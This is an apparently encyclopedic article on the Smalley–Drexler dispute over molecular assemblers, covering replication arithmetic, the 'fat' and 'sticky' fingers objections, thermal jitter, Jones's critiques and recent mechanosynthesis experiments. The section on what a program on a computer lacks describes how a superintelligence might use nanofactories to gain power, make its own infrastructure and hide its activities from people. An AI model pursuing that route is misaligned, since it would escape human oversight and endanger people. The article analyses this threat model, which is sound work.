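# The Smalley–Drexler dispute over molecular assemblers and its effect on AI risk arguments

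## What Drexler proposed and why AI risk writers took it up

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building things with machines the size of large molecules. The machines would bring reactive molecules together at chosen points, producing objects in which nearly every atom sits where the designer wanted it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea between 1981 and 1992. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that its central device was impossible, and the two men debated the question in print until the end of 2003. By then the idea had little standing among scientists. A small group of writers worried about artificial intelligence took it more seriously, because it gave them a way to explain how a clever computer program could gain physical power over the world.

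### Assemblers

People now use "nanotechnology" for much ordinary materials science, including carbon nanotubes. Drexler meant something narrower when he began using the word in the mid-1980s. He repeated his definition to Smalley in 2003, in the exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, a cover story for the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Under that definition, a molecular assembler is a device that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. It would carry out mechanosynthesis, which Drexler (1992) uses in *Nanosystems* to mean chemistry in which a mechanical device guides the reaction.

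In ordinary chemistry, molecules move randomly through a liquid or gas and react if they collide at the right angle with enough energy. The chemist chooses the ingredients, the temperature and the solvent. If a large molecule has two identical bonds, chemists need elaborate methods to make a reaction happen at one and not the other. A machine that holds the large molecule still and carries the small one to the right spot can pick the bond by its position alone.

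In *Molecular engineering*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* while he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Drexler (1981) argued that people could reach such machines by starting from the ones in living cells. Bacteria will make new proteins if given the genes, and proteins already serve as mechanical parts: collagen works as cable, the bacterial flagellum has a rotary motor, and an enzyme's binding pocket works as a clamp. Designed proteins could therefore form a machine that holds and positions reactive molecules. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, which limits what they can make, so Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of parts, compact and strongly bonded in three dimensions, that could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures. This progression from soft machines to stiff ones is the protein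 route.

Drexler's proposal faced an obvious obstacle in 1981, since nobody could predict what shape a natural protein would fold into. Drexler argued that engineers have an easier job than biologists because they can choose which proteins to make, while biologists must explain the ones that evolved. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, engineers would still have 10^600 to choose from. He wrote that a sceptic would have to hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the next, stiffer generation of machines. He offered no date and warned twice against underestimating the time and effort required.

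### How one machine becomes many

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide public, mostly because an assembler that can build almost anything of the right kind can build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the passage in which he describes such a replicator as a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, conveyors that bring in molecules, and a reader that turns a coded tape into movements of the arm. He estimated that the whole replicator, with more arms, chemical processing and a simple computer, would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that places a million atoms a second would place a billion in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide.

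One machine working alone for ten hours would make 36 copies. But the copies copy themselves too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *t* seconds there are 2^(*t*/1000) of them. If each is a billion carbon atoms, it weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and the sum goes like this:

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 1 | 2 | 0.04 picograms |
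| 2.8 hours | 10 | 1,024 | 20 picograms |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 7 × 10^19 | 1.5 tonnes |

After ten hours, the replicators would still be barely visible, but eight hours later they would weigh more than a tonne. This growth could continue only while raw material and energy kept arriving and heat kept leaving. Drexler noted the limits on materials and energy in the same passage, which describes the replicators floating in a bottle of prepared chemicals.

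### Nanofactories

*Nanosystems*, the technical book that grew out of Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis, moved away from the free-floating replicator. Its central machine is the nanofactory, a desktop-scale factory of molecular machines that builds atomically precise products. Inside it, the smallest devices join molecules into parts, and progressively larger devices join those parts into bigger ones. Drexler told Smalley that these factories contain "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A nanofactory can still replicate, but it does so by running a program to build another nanofactory.

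Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject as a possible source of global catastrophe, lists the performance Drexler claimed in 1992. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, the factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours), and production systems could double their own equipment in the same time. Drexler explained these speeds in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). A conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, with parts one nanometre apart, delivers 100 million parts a second. At a hundredth of that rate, to allow for everything else the factory must do, a metre-scale nanofactory could still make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. Drexler had used the same two figures, a million operations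 a second and a thousand seconds, for a different machine in 1986.

In the same conversation Drexler said that *Engines of Creation* tried to describe the limits of what might ever be possible, while *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively for a narrower set of materials and products. He complained that critics treated objections to one book as objections to the other. By then he called the technology "atomically precise manufacturing", partly to avoid the older terms.

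### Smalley and the exchanges of 2001 to 2003

Smalley (1943–2005) was a physical chemist at Rice University in Houston, known for designing and building his own instruments. In 1985 he, Robert Curl and Harold Kroto vaporised graphite with a laser and found a football-shaped molecule of sixty carbon atoms, the first of the family he named fullerenes. The three shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry equally, according to the Nobel Foundation's page *Richard E. Smalley*. He used the prize to press Washington for a national research programme in nanoscale science. His obituary in Physics Today, *Richard Errett Smalley*, calls his 1999 testimony to the House of Representatives a key factor in the creation of the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. He was the only academic at the White House when President George W. Bush signed the programme into law.

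Smalley owed some of his interest in nanotechnology to Drexler. Curl, Adams and Weisman (2021), in *Richard E. Smalley*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, trace that interest to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman and to new microscopes, and leave Drexler out of that account. But Smalley told Drexler in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event" that started him in nanotechnology. He wrote this at the start of a letter that also apologised for any offence, so he may have been partly motivated by courtesy, but he said it publicly, gave a specific book and date, and was describing his own experience.

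Drexler, born in 1955, came from engineering. When *Engines of Creation* appeared, he was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and had founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to prepare society for technologies like molecular assemblers. In the book, he warned that replicators could escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, raised similar fears in a widely read essay for *Wired*. Smalley believed that such talk threatened public support for the research he had campaigned for.

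- **September 2001.** *Scientific American* printed both men in one issue. Drexler (2001), in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, made the case for molecular machines, and Smalley made the case against in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001).
- **Later in 2001.** Drexler and seven colleagues, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas among them, published a rebuttal, "A Debate About Assemblers", on the website of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.
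- **16 April 2003.** Drexler sent Smalley an open letter through the Foresight Institute, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. Smalley promised an answer within weeks.
- **2 July 2003.** Having heard nothing, Drexler (2003) wrote again, in *Toward closure*.
- **1 December 2003.** *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the April letter, Smalley's reply, Drexler's response and a closing letter from Smalley.

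### What a program on a computer lacks

Drexler linked his machines to AI from the beginning. In "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of his 1986 book, he wrote that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats to people". He later worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) lists the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the futurists who wrote about the technology, and notes that some of them warn that advanced AI systems could use it to wipe out humanity. Rintamaki wants to build the technology and does not share this worry.

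Assemblers attracted AI risk writers because they seemed to solve a practical problem that a superintelligence would face. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, would still be a program running on computers. It could have some physical effect by persuading, paying or deceiving people, or by taking over networked machines, but all of these methods depend on people to run the power stations, make the chips and replace the disks. An AI that turned on those people, or simply meant to do without them, would need energy, chips and physical labour that it could maintain without human help. Otherwise its own computers would eventually stop running. Building the infrastructure to supply these with conventional mines, factories and robots would probably take many years, in full view of the people it was meant to replace.

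A nanofactory that performed as Drexler specified would cover almost all of this. Data files would control it, and a program can write those. Its raw materials would be common elements, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that it could draw carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen from the atmosphere. It would need no workers. Drexler argued in 1981 that molecular production could be fully automated, so that labour costs, including the labour of making more production equipment, could approach zero. The nanofactory could make computers and solar cells, and could copy itself within hours. Open Philanthropy noted that such a technology would require only a small manufacturing base. It was considering human weapon-makers, but the point also applies to an AI trying to hide its activities.

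The protein route to the first nanofactory matters more to the AI argument than the finished factory does. The route begins with designing a protein and having bacteria make it. Laboratories can already make proteins this way, but they don't have the design, and designing it is the kind of work a superintelligence would be good at. A person or an automated laboratory would still have to mix the first batch.

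### Four questions

Whether nanotechnology could serve an AI in this way depends on four questions, and in much of the argument since 2001, people have mistakenly used evidence about one question to answer another.

Calculations, simulations and comparisons with living cells can help determine whether physics permits assemblers. The first two parts of *Nanosystems* address this question, with chapters on thermal vibration, placement errors, radiation damage and waste heat. The answer depends on the kind of assembler. A proof that no machine can build every possible object would not rule out a machine that builds only certain stiff solids. Drexler's own claims varied in scope. In *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that assemblers could build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", though he noted even there that they could not build everything. *Nanosystems* defended a smaller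 range of products.

Humans can build molecular assemblers only if a series of workable steps leads to them from existing tools, and physics may well allow objects that cannot be built this way. Most of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed around 2015 thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, but one of them, the physicist Richard Jones, doubted that anyone could get from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones.

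How long it would take to build nanofactories depends as much on money and organisation as on chemistry. Drexler said in 2015 that he did not expect them within ten years, though a well-organised and properly focused effort might possibly manage it. In the line under the title of Smalley's 2001 article, the answer to how soon we will see Drexler's robots is "never". That answer rests on physics, so if the physics turned out to be wrong, readers would learn nothing from it about the date.

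Whether a superintelligence could speed up work on molecular assemblers depends on why that work is slow. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because researchers could not agree on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it. Jones attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science. If Drexler is right, the field mostly lacks better thinking, and a very capable AI might cut decades to something much shorter. If Jones is right, much of the delay comes from experiments that fail for unforeseen reasons, and an AI would have to run experiments too, though perhaps fewer. Drexler has since argued that AI is already helping, in a newsletter post titled *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*.

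The AI risk argument requires that molecular assemblers be physically possible and that a superintelligence could build them. It does not depend on whether humans will ever build them without AI, or on whether any government funds the work. The decades without a human-built assembler are therefore only indirect evidence against the argument, to the extent that they point to a physical barrier or to experiments that no amount of intelligence could speed up.

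## The theoretical arguments between Smalley and Drexler

Smalley was arguing against Drexler's assemblers several years before the magazine article that made the dispute famous. Bishop (1997), a supporter of Drexler, quoted an early version of the argument in a mailing-list message. In it, Smalley conceded more than he did later, writing that above one nanometre the mechanical assembler "almost certainly will work". He thought the problem lay in the last cubic nanometre, where the new bond forms. Every atom within a few bond lengths of that spot influences the reaction, and each can move in three directions, so ten atoms have thirty separate motions. A robot could guarantee the right product only by controlling all of them, he argued. It would need a finger for each atom, and the fingers, which are also made of atoms, would not fit in the space.

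Smalley aimed this argument at a "universal assembler", one that could build anything. Bishop answered that Drexler did not particularly advocate a universal assembler, and that catalysts, which Smalley discussed in his next section, already steer reactions down one path among many.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made the same argument in a 2001 Scientific American article, and Finney (2001), in *Re*, copied its main passages to a mailing list. Smalley wrote that an atom moves to lower the energy of its surroundings, and that the electronic "glue" holding it depends on the exact position and identity of every atom nearby. An arm that inserts one atom therefore has to control the neighbours as well. The fat fingers objection is that a machine with an extra arm for each neighbour wouldn't have room for them all, because the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across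 and the tips of the arms can't be smaller than the atoms they consist of. The sticky fingers objection is that the atom will bond to the manipulator, so the machine will often be unable to release it in the right spot. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world".

Smalley's premises were too weak to support his conclusion. A machine that *often* fails to release an atom will sometimes succeed, and a designer needs only the cases where it succeeds.

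Smalley also calculated how long a nanobot would take to build something, assuming it could place a billion atoms a second. A single nanobot would need 6 × 10^14 seconds, or about 19 million years, to place a mole of atoms (6 × 10^23, the standard quantity in chemistry), so it would be useless for making anything a person could hold. But at the same rate, a machine made of a billion atoms could copy itself in one second. After sixty doublings there would be about 10^18 machines, which together could place a mole of atoms in half a millisecond. Smalley therefore directed his criticism at machines that copy themselves.

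The sum is correct, but it doesn't count against a nanofactory, which would contain enormous numbers of arms. Drexler's target was a kilogram of product in 10,000 seconds from devices that each perform a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon is 5 × 10^25 atoms, so if each operation adds one atom, the factory needs 5 × 10^15 arms. Rintamaki puts the arm in *Nanosystems* at 4 million atoms. If those atoms were carbon, all the arms together would weigh about 0.4 grams. In 1997, when Smalley thought a useful assembler might have to be as big as a cubic centimetre, Bishop argued that what matters is how many atoms a machine places each second compared with how many it contains. Drexler's arm would place as many atoms as it contains every four seconds. But making the first few quadrillion arms would require machines that make more machines, so Smalley was right that the proposal depends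 on some form of self-copying.

### Molecules instead of atoms

Later in 2001, Drexler and seven co-authors published a rebuttal along with a reply to George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had criticised assemblers in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Smalley, according to Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*. Drexler later cited the rebuttal for its central claim, that proposed assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". Two of the co-authors, Freitas and Merkle, set out the case at length in their 2004 book.

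Freitas and Merkle first addressed how many manipulator "fingers" a reaction needs. Smalley had originally written that chemistry is the concerted motion of at least ten atoms, and in 2001 he gave the number as five to fifteen. Freitas and Merkle answered that most reactions involve fewer than five reactants and many involve only two. One reactant can be fixed to a surface while a single tip brings the other. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle ends in a few atoms.

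This reply is incomplete because Smalley was counting atoms, while Freitas and Merkle were counting reactants. A reactant may contain a dozen atoms, all of which can move during the reaction. Drexler supplied the missing step in 2003, explaining that atoms in a molecule are bonded to their neighbours and that those bonds hold them in place while the molecule reacts. Smalley's premise that atoms are sticky therefore implies that the extra fingers are unnecessary.

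Freitas and Merkle answered Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection by pointing to the ribosome, the structure in every living cell that builds proteins. It holds amino acids in position, joins them one after another in the order that a genetic message specifies, and releases them. The ribosome could not work if the release problem were fundamental, so the general objection fails. The ribosome is much weaker evidence for Drexler's particular machines, because it makes one kind of bond, in water, between molecules that cells have prepared for the purpose. Freitas and Merkle argued that nobody had given a reason why proteins should be the only structures that a positioning machine could make. This shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic but does not show that diamond can be built.

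A tool can release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, or if the tool can weaken its bond to the load. Drexler illustrated a reaction of the second kind in Baum's cover story of December 2003. A tool carries a reactive carbon group to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the group inserts itself. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds still holding the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. Merkle and a colleague had calculated a reaction of this type on diamond. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) demonstrated release in the laboratory in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, they placed and released pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites in 84 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the step.

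In his open letter of April 2003, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that his proposal "is, and always has been" to position reactive molecules, and he cited technical papers going back to 1981. He also called for an independent scientific review and pointed to Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

The charge that Smalley had misrepresented Drexler's proposals was fair for the technical papers but less so for the popular book, *Engines of Creation*. Its replicator has an arm that places a million atoms a second, so readers had some reason to picture a machine picking up atoms like bricks. Smalley accurately described what had "become popular to imagine", but his headline named Drexler and declared the robots impossible forever. To support that claim, he needed to answer *Nanosystems*.

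### Enzymes, water and steel

In his reply, Smalley took Drexler's letter as agreement that "Smalley fingers" could never work. He then extended the objection to molecules, arguing that a molecule brings several atoms with it and so would need even more fingers than a single atom. This argument was weak because it ignored the bonds inside the molecule.

Smalley's better argument started from Drexler's phrase "like enzymes and ribosomes". Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and Smalley agreed that a machine using them could do precise chemistry. But he asked where the machine would get them, and whether it would have a living cell inside, with water and nutrients, to produce them. He also asked how it would pick the right enzyme, hold it correctly, notice when one was damaged, and detect and correct errors. Enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, so they cannot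 build anything that water destroys. He argued that living things make nothing like a silicon crystal, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and asked how such a machine could ever make a radio or a laser.

Smalley argued that if Drexler's machines needed water, they could make little more than living things make. If they didn't, Drexler was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", which Smalley asked him to describe.

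Drexler replied that nanofactories contain no enzymes, which he had mentioned only as examples of things that do precise chemistry without extra fingers. His proposed chemistry needs no liquid. Conveyors and arms, rather than a solvent, would bring molecules together. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can stabilise the intermediate stages of a reaction as a solvent does, or imitate a catalyst. Making steel and silicon does not require enzymes either, since chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and carbon nanotubes without them. Some of these grow from hot gas in a process called chemical vapour deposition. Drexler proposed adding control over position to known reactions.

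Smalley remained unsatisfied, and wrote in his closing letter that Drexler's arm would need an enzyme-like tool at its end, that any such system needs a liquid, and that for known enzymes the liquid has to be water. The last claim is false. The reply in Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cited work by Zaks and Klibanov, published in *Science* in 1984, showing that many enzymes still function in organic solvents with little or no water. A few, including a lipase and an alcohol dehydrogenase, even act on vapours. Klibanov had noted that water often causes unwanted side reactions.

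Enzymes that work when dry still do the chemistry of living things, and none of them makes silicon crystals. The growth of diamond from gas is a better answer to Smalley's objection because it shows that stiff solids can form without enzymes or water, though not that a machine could direct the growth atom by atom. The question about water remains serious for the protein route, where the first machines would be proteins in water that had to build parts for machines that can't tolerate water. Smalley came close to this problem when he asked what would replace water's role in shaping molecules, but he asked it about the finished factory, where the problem doesn't arise.

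### Steering a reaction through many dimensions

In the rest of his closing letter, Smalley returned to his 1997 argument. He compared chemistry to love, saying that nobody can make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that a reaction follows a path through a space with many dimensions, one for each way each atom can move, and that a robot arm controls only a few of them. Pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want".

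Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, gave the clearest answer to Smalley's argument. He had written a book against Drexler's approach, *Soft Machines*, and kept a blog of the same name. In a post there, *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, he argued that Smalley's reasoning, if sound, would make ordinary chemistry impossible too. Chemicals heated in a flask react to form the product without any fingers to control the atoms.

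The reaction tends to follow one path because the energies of the different arrangements of atoms form a kind of landscape. The starting molecules sit in one deep valley and the products in another, with a mountain pass between them. Atoms tend to move towards lower energy, so the reaction runs along the valley and over the pass, with almost no chance of climbing the mountains on either side. There may be a few side valleys leading to unwanted products. The landscape constrains nearly all of the thirty motions, so nobody has to control them all. Fixing one molecule to a surface and holding the other in position leaves even fewer free motions, which should make the problem easier. Chris Phoenix, an advocate of Drexler's approach, compared this in the comments to draining a swamp, because stiff surfaces remove many of the muddy pools that a reaction might fall into.

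Jones still thought the real test was experimental, and his defence applied only if the starting point and the product were both sensible, meaning that each corresponded to a stable arrangement. A related point is the only part of Smalley's closing letter that still holds up. Drexler had written that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer must choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of conditions and targets that work reliably "can be anything but a very, very short list".

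Nobody could say from theory in 2003 which reactions would work, because that has to be found by trying them. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probes, made a similar but better-informed complaint. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis and raised flawed objections to its chemistry. He also said he had never understood why advocates thought a scheme that works for one material would extend to practically every element in the periodic table. A short list of working reactions would not rule out assemblers, but it would limit them to a few materials. The argument would then depend on whether those materials were enough to build another assembler.

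The reactions on the list also have to be very reliable. A chemist can throw away the 10 per cent of a batch that went wrong, but when a machine builds a single object step by step, any uncorrected error leaves a defect in that object. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, 100 steps in a row will all succeed only about once in twenty attempts. If Drexler's arm of 4 million atoms took one step per atom, the error rate would have to be below about one in six million steps for even half of the arms to be perfect. Error correction would relax this requirement a great deal, which is why Smalley's question about detecting and correcting errors was one of his best. Drexler answered it in a single sentence about noise margins and redundancy, with a reference to *Nanosystems*.

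Two decades later there is some evidence about how designers might lengthen the list. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, describes a molecular tool that left carbon on a silicon surface in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team replaced the germanium atom at the tip with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 63 of them at 4 K and 100 at 77 K. This large gain from a small design change shows Drexler's advice to "choose different conditions" working for one reaction. But 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent, far above one in six million.

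### Drexler's case for speed and precision

Drexler argued that holding molecules in position should make reactions both fast and reliable. If a machine holds two molecules at the best angle, their vibrations bring them together more than 10^12 times a second, so a machine that takes a microsecond over each step gives them over a million chances to react. Holding them in place also keeps them away from anything else they might react with. For "suitably chosen reactants", Drexler concluded, a device could perform a million steps a second with the reliability of a computer's switches.

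The words "suitably chosen" matter a good deal here. In the standard theory of reaction rates, the number of reactions per second is (*k*_B*T*/*h*) × e^(−*E*/*k*_B*T*), where *E* is the energy barrier, *T* the temperature, *k*_B Boltzmann's constant and *h* Planck's constant. At room temperature the first factor is about 6 × 10^12 a second. If a machine allows a microsecond per step and tolerates one missed reaction in 10^13, the rate has to be about 3 × 10^7 a second, so the barrier can be no higher than about 30 kilojoules per mole. Reactions that take an hour at room temperature have barriers of around 94 kilojoules per mole. A tool can lower a barrier by pushing, but Drexler's machines generally need very reactive molecules that will bond to almost anything they touch.

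A very reactive molecule bonds as readily with the wrong atom as with the right one. Ordinary chemistry relies mostly on differences between the atoms for selectivity, while Drexler's machines would rely on position, so his scheme depends on whether the tip holding the molecule stays where the machine puts it.

### How much a tool tip jitters

Heat keeps every object in motion, and a very small object visibly so. A tool tip on an arm behaves like a weight on a spring. Its stiffness, *k*, is the force needed to push it a given distance: a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) moves a tenth of a nanometre under a billionth of a newton. Physics gives each such spring an average thermal energy of half of *k*_B*T*, and the energy stored in a spring is half of *k* times the square of the displacement. Setting the two equal gives the typical jitter:

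σ = √(*k*_B*T* / *k*)

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the thermal energy *k*_B*T* is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. The carbon–carbon bond in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, a convenient length for comparison.

| Stiffness | Jitter at 300 K | Jitter as a share of a carbon–carbon bond | Chance, at any instant, of straying a full bond length to one side | Jitter at 4 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N/m | 0.02 nm | 13% | 2 in 10^14 | 0.002 nm |
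| 1 N/m | 0.06 nm | 42% | 0.8% | 0.007 nm |
| 0.1 N/m | 0.2 nm | 132% | 22% | 0.02 nm |

Jitter falls only with the square root of stiffness, but the chance of a large excursion falls much faster. A tip at 10 N/m practically never reaches the neighbouring atom. A tip at 1 N/m is over it nearly 1 per cent of the time, and would reach it repeatedly during a single operation because the tip vibrates many times. At 0.1 N/m, the tip can hardly be aimed at a particular atom. Drexler's chemistry relies on position to choose the bond, so it works with the stiffness values at the top of the table but fails with those at the bottom.

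Drexler wanted to use diamond because it is so stiff. A machine becomes less stiff as it shrinks, even if its shape and material stay the same, so tiny arms must be stubby or made of a stiffer material. Take a solid rod 100 nanometres long and 30 across, clamped at one end. In diamond, its free end has a sideways stiffness of about 120 N/m and a thermal jitter of 0.006 nanometres. A typical folded protein is roughly 300 times less stiff than diamond, so the same rod made of protein has a stiffness of about 0.4 N/m and a jitter of 0.11 nanometres. Enzymes can still do precise chemistry because they wrap around the molecule they work on and hold it from several sides, instead of reaching out to it with an arm. The first machines on the protein route would have to work more like enzymes, which would limit what they could build.

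The table also bears on the recent experiments, because a tool with a stiffness of only 0.1 N/m is as steady at 4 K as one of 7.5 N/m at room temperature. Experiments at 4 K show which reactions are possible, but they are a weak test of whether small arms could do the same work in a factory at room temperature. Even at 4 K, the tool used by Cowie and colleagues sometimes pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of placing its carbon, and they name sideways flexing of the tool as one possible reason.

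### Jones's objections

Neither man persuaded the other, but Drexler seems to have won over many outsiders. Jones reported on Soft Machines that a friend at the University of Pennsylvania had asked her second-year class to study the debate and pick a winner, and an overwhelming majority chose Drexler. Jones told his fellow sceptics to accept that Smalley's case was not decisive, and told Drexler's supporters that good grounds for doubt remained. He later presented many of those grounds as research questions in a Soft Machines post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

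Jones accepted that *Nanosystems* laid out the right way to calculate thermal motion and that its calculation for the robot arm was fine as far as it went. But the arm was almost the only thing anyone had done the calculation for, and in his view it was "absurdly simple", with no interlocking parts. A factory needs gears, bearings and pumps whose parts fit together while they and their mountings all shake. His department's workshop could cut a one-inch piece to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. The same proportion on a 10-nanometre part is 0.001 nanometres. A solid diamond cube that size would meet this tolerance, since its width varies by less than that at room temperature. The diamond rod described above, whose tip jitters by 0.006 nanometres, would miss it by a factor of six.

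Phoenix called the comparison a red herring. He argued that molecular surfaces give a little and don't wear when they flex, so they don't need such tight fits. A designer could make the inner part of a bearing slightly too large and let the outer ring stretch. Jones told him to calculate the forces. Phoenix cited figures from *Nanosystems* suggesting that the gap in a bearing could vary by 0.06 nanometres without much effect on how easily it turned. Jones answered that the force between the surfaces rises steeply as the gap closes, and that simulations of diamond surfaces under such forces showed substantial friction. He also thought there was an uncomfortably small margin before atoms in the squeezed surfaces would form new bonds.

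Phoenix's last point was that a factory needs only a few kinds of bearing, and designers can search a huge range of possibilities for ones that work. Drexler had used the same reasoning about protein sequences in 1981. It is a good argument against the claim that no bearing can work, but Jones claimed only that nobody had done enough calculations to know.

Jones had another worry about surfaces. As machines shrink, more of their atoms lie on the outside, and atoms on an exposed surface often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters, for example, have a coating like graphite. Drexler's gears and bearings are nearly all surface, and many have strained bonds, so they might change shape as soon as they were made. One of Drexler's supporters accepted in the comments that this would rule out a large number of designs, but suggested that engineers might learn to exploit the rearrangements.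 Friction could also set off rearrangements, because parts with so much surface, running at the high power Drexler intended, could generate enough heat. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low.

The factory must also keep its interior perfectly clean while taking in raw materials. Drexler's idea of drawing them from the air makes this harder, because a single stray water or oxygen molecule can react with an exposed tool. *Nanosystems* sketches a wheel that would admit only selected molecules, and its supporters cite the pumps in cell membranes as proof that such sorting is possible. Jones replied that those pumps must be flexible to work and that they let some of the wrong molecules through. He wrote that the book's electric motor was also only an outline, and that its design depended on electrons crossing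 a gap whose width would have to stay extremely steady.

Freitas and Merkle called Jones's points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that this is a matter of opinion until the work is under way. Rintamaki, who sides with the supporters, thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with the complaints about positional uncertainty, the feasibility of mechanosynthesis and error correction. That is true of the arm, as Jones agreed, but the design of the rest of the factory was incomplete. Even Kurzweil, who sides with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, grants that nobody had fully specified the design of an assembler.

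### The case for soft machines

Jones disagreed more deeply with Drexler about what engineers can conclude from living cells. In Jones's summary in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Drexler argued that biology does remarkable things with poor materials and the accidents of evolution, so engineers with better materials should do much better. Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009) reprints a comment in which Jones describes *Soft Machines* as a refutation of this argument.

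In his view, the soft materials are part of the reason cells work. Proteins fold because random thermal motion moves them through different arrangements. Many molecular motors also use this motion to move, and they change shape to do their work. A diamond machine has to suppress the same motion. The ribosome therefore shows that a machine of molecular size can build things to a program, but not whether stiff machines could do the same in a vacuum. This limits the examples that Drexler and his allies relied on most when they answered Smalley.

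A supporter replying to *The hard limits of hard nanotech* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that scanning probe microscopes have positioned tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades, despite thermal motion. But such a microscope is large and rigid, and only the last few atoms of its tip are at the scale in question. It shows that a tip on a stiff support can be steady enough, whereas Drexler needs the support to be tiny as well. The supporter also noted that the inside of a cell looks so hostile to engineering that one would hardly expect it to work, and took this as a reason to distrust intuitions about what nanotechnology can't do. This reasoning applies equally to Jones's intuitions and Drexler's.

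Jones found the step from soft machines to hard ones the most difficult to imagine. The two need incompatible environments and opposite design rules, and he wrote in his list of challenges that he didn't see how anyone could get from one to the other. Drexler's letter to Smalley had described the whole route in one sentence. Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for a programme to build the machines, he would reject it, offer $2 million for preliminary studies, and invite the applicants back in two years.

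In 2014, Richard Jones thought it was "completely unclear" how anyone would make the transition, but also thought it was impossible to rule out on specific technical grounds, according to notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell (*A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*, 2014).

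## Simulations and laboratory experiments on building with single molecules

Jones wanted calculations and experiments on particular reactions, and a small group of Drexler's allies had already started on both. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose 2004 book answered Smalley's finger objections, began working together in the autumn of 2000 at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. Their informal group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries by 2010, according to *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page the two men still maintain. They wanted to build a nanofactory out of diamondoid. The collaboration used that word for diamond and any other solid of similar stiffness, including sapphire and carbon nanotubes, though chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

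They planned to build diamond by mechanosynthesis first, then program long sequences of these reactions to make complex structures. They would then run huge numbers of production lines at once and use those to build a nanofactory. Nearly all their published work was about the reactions, and nearly all of it consisted of calculations.

### A tool for placing two carbon atoms

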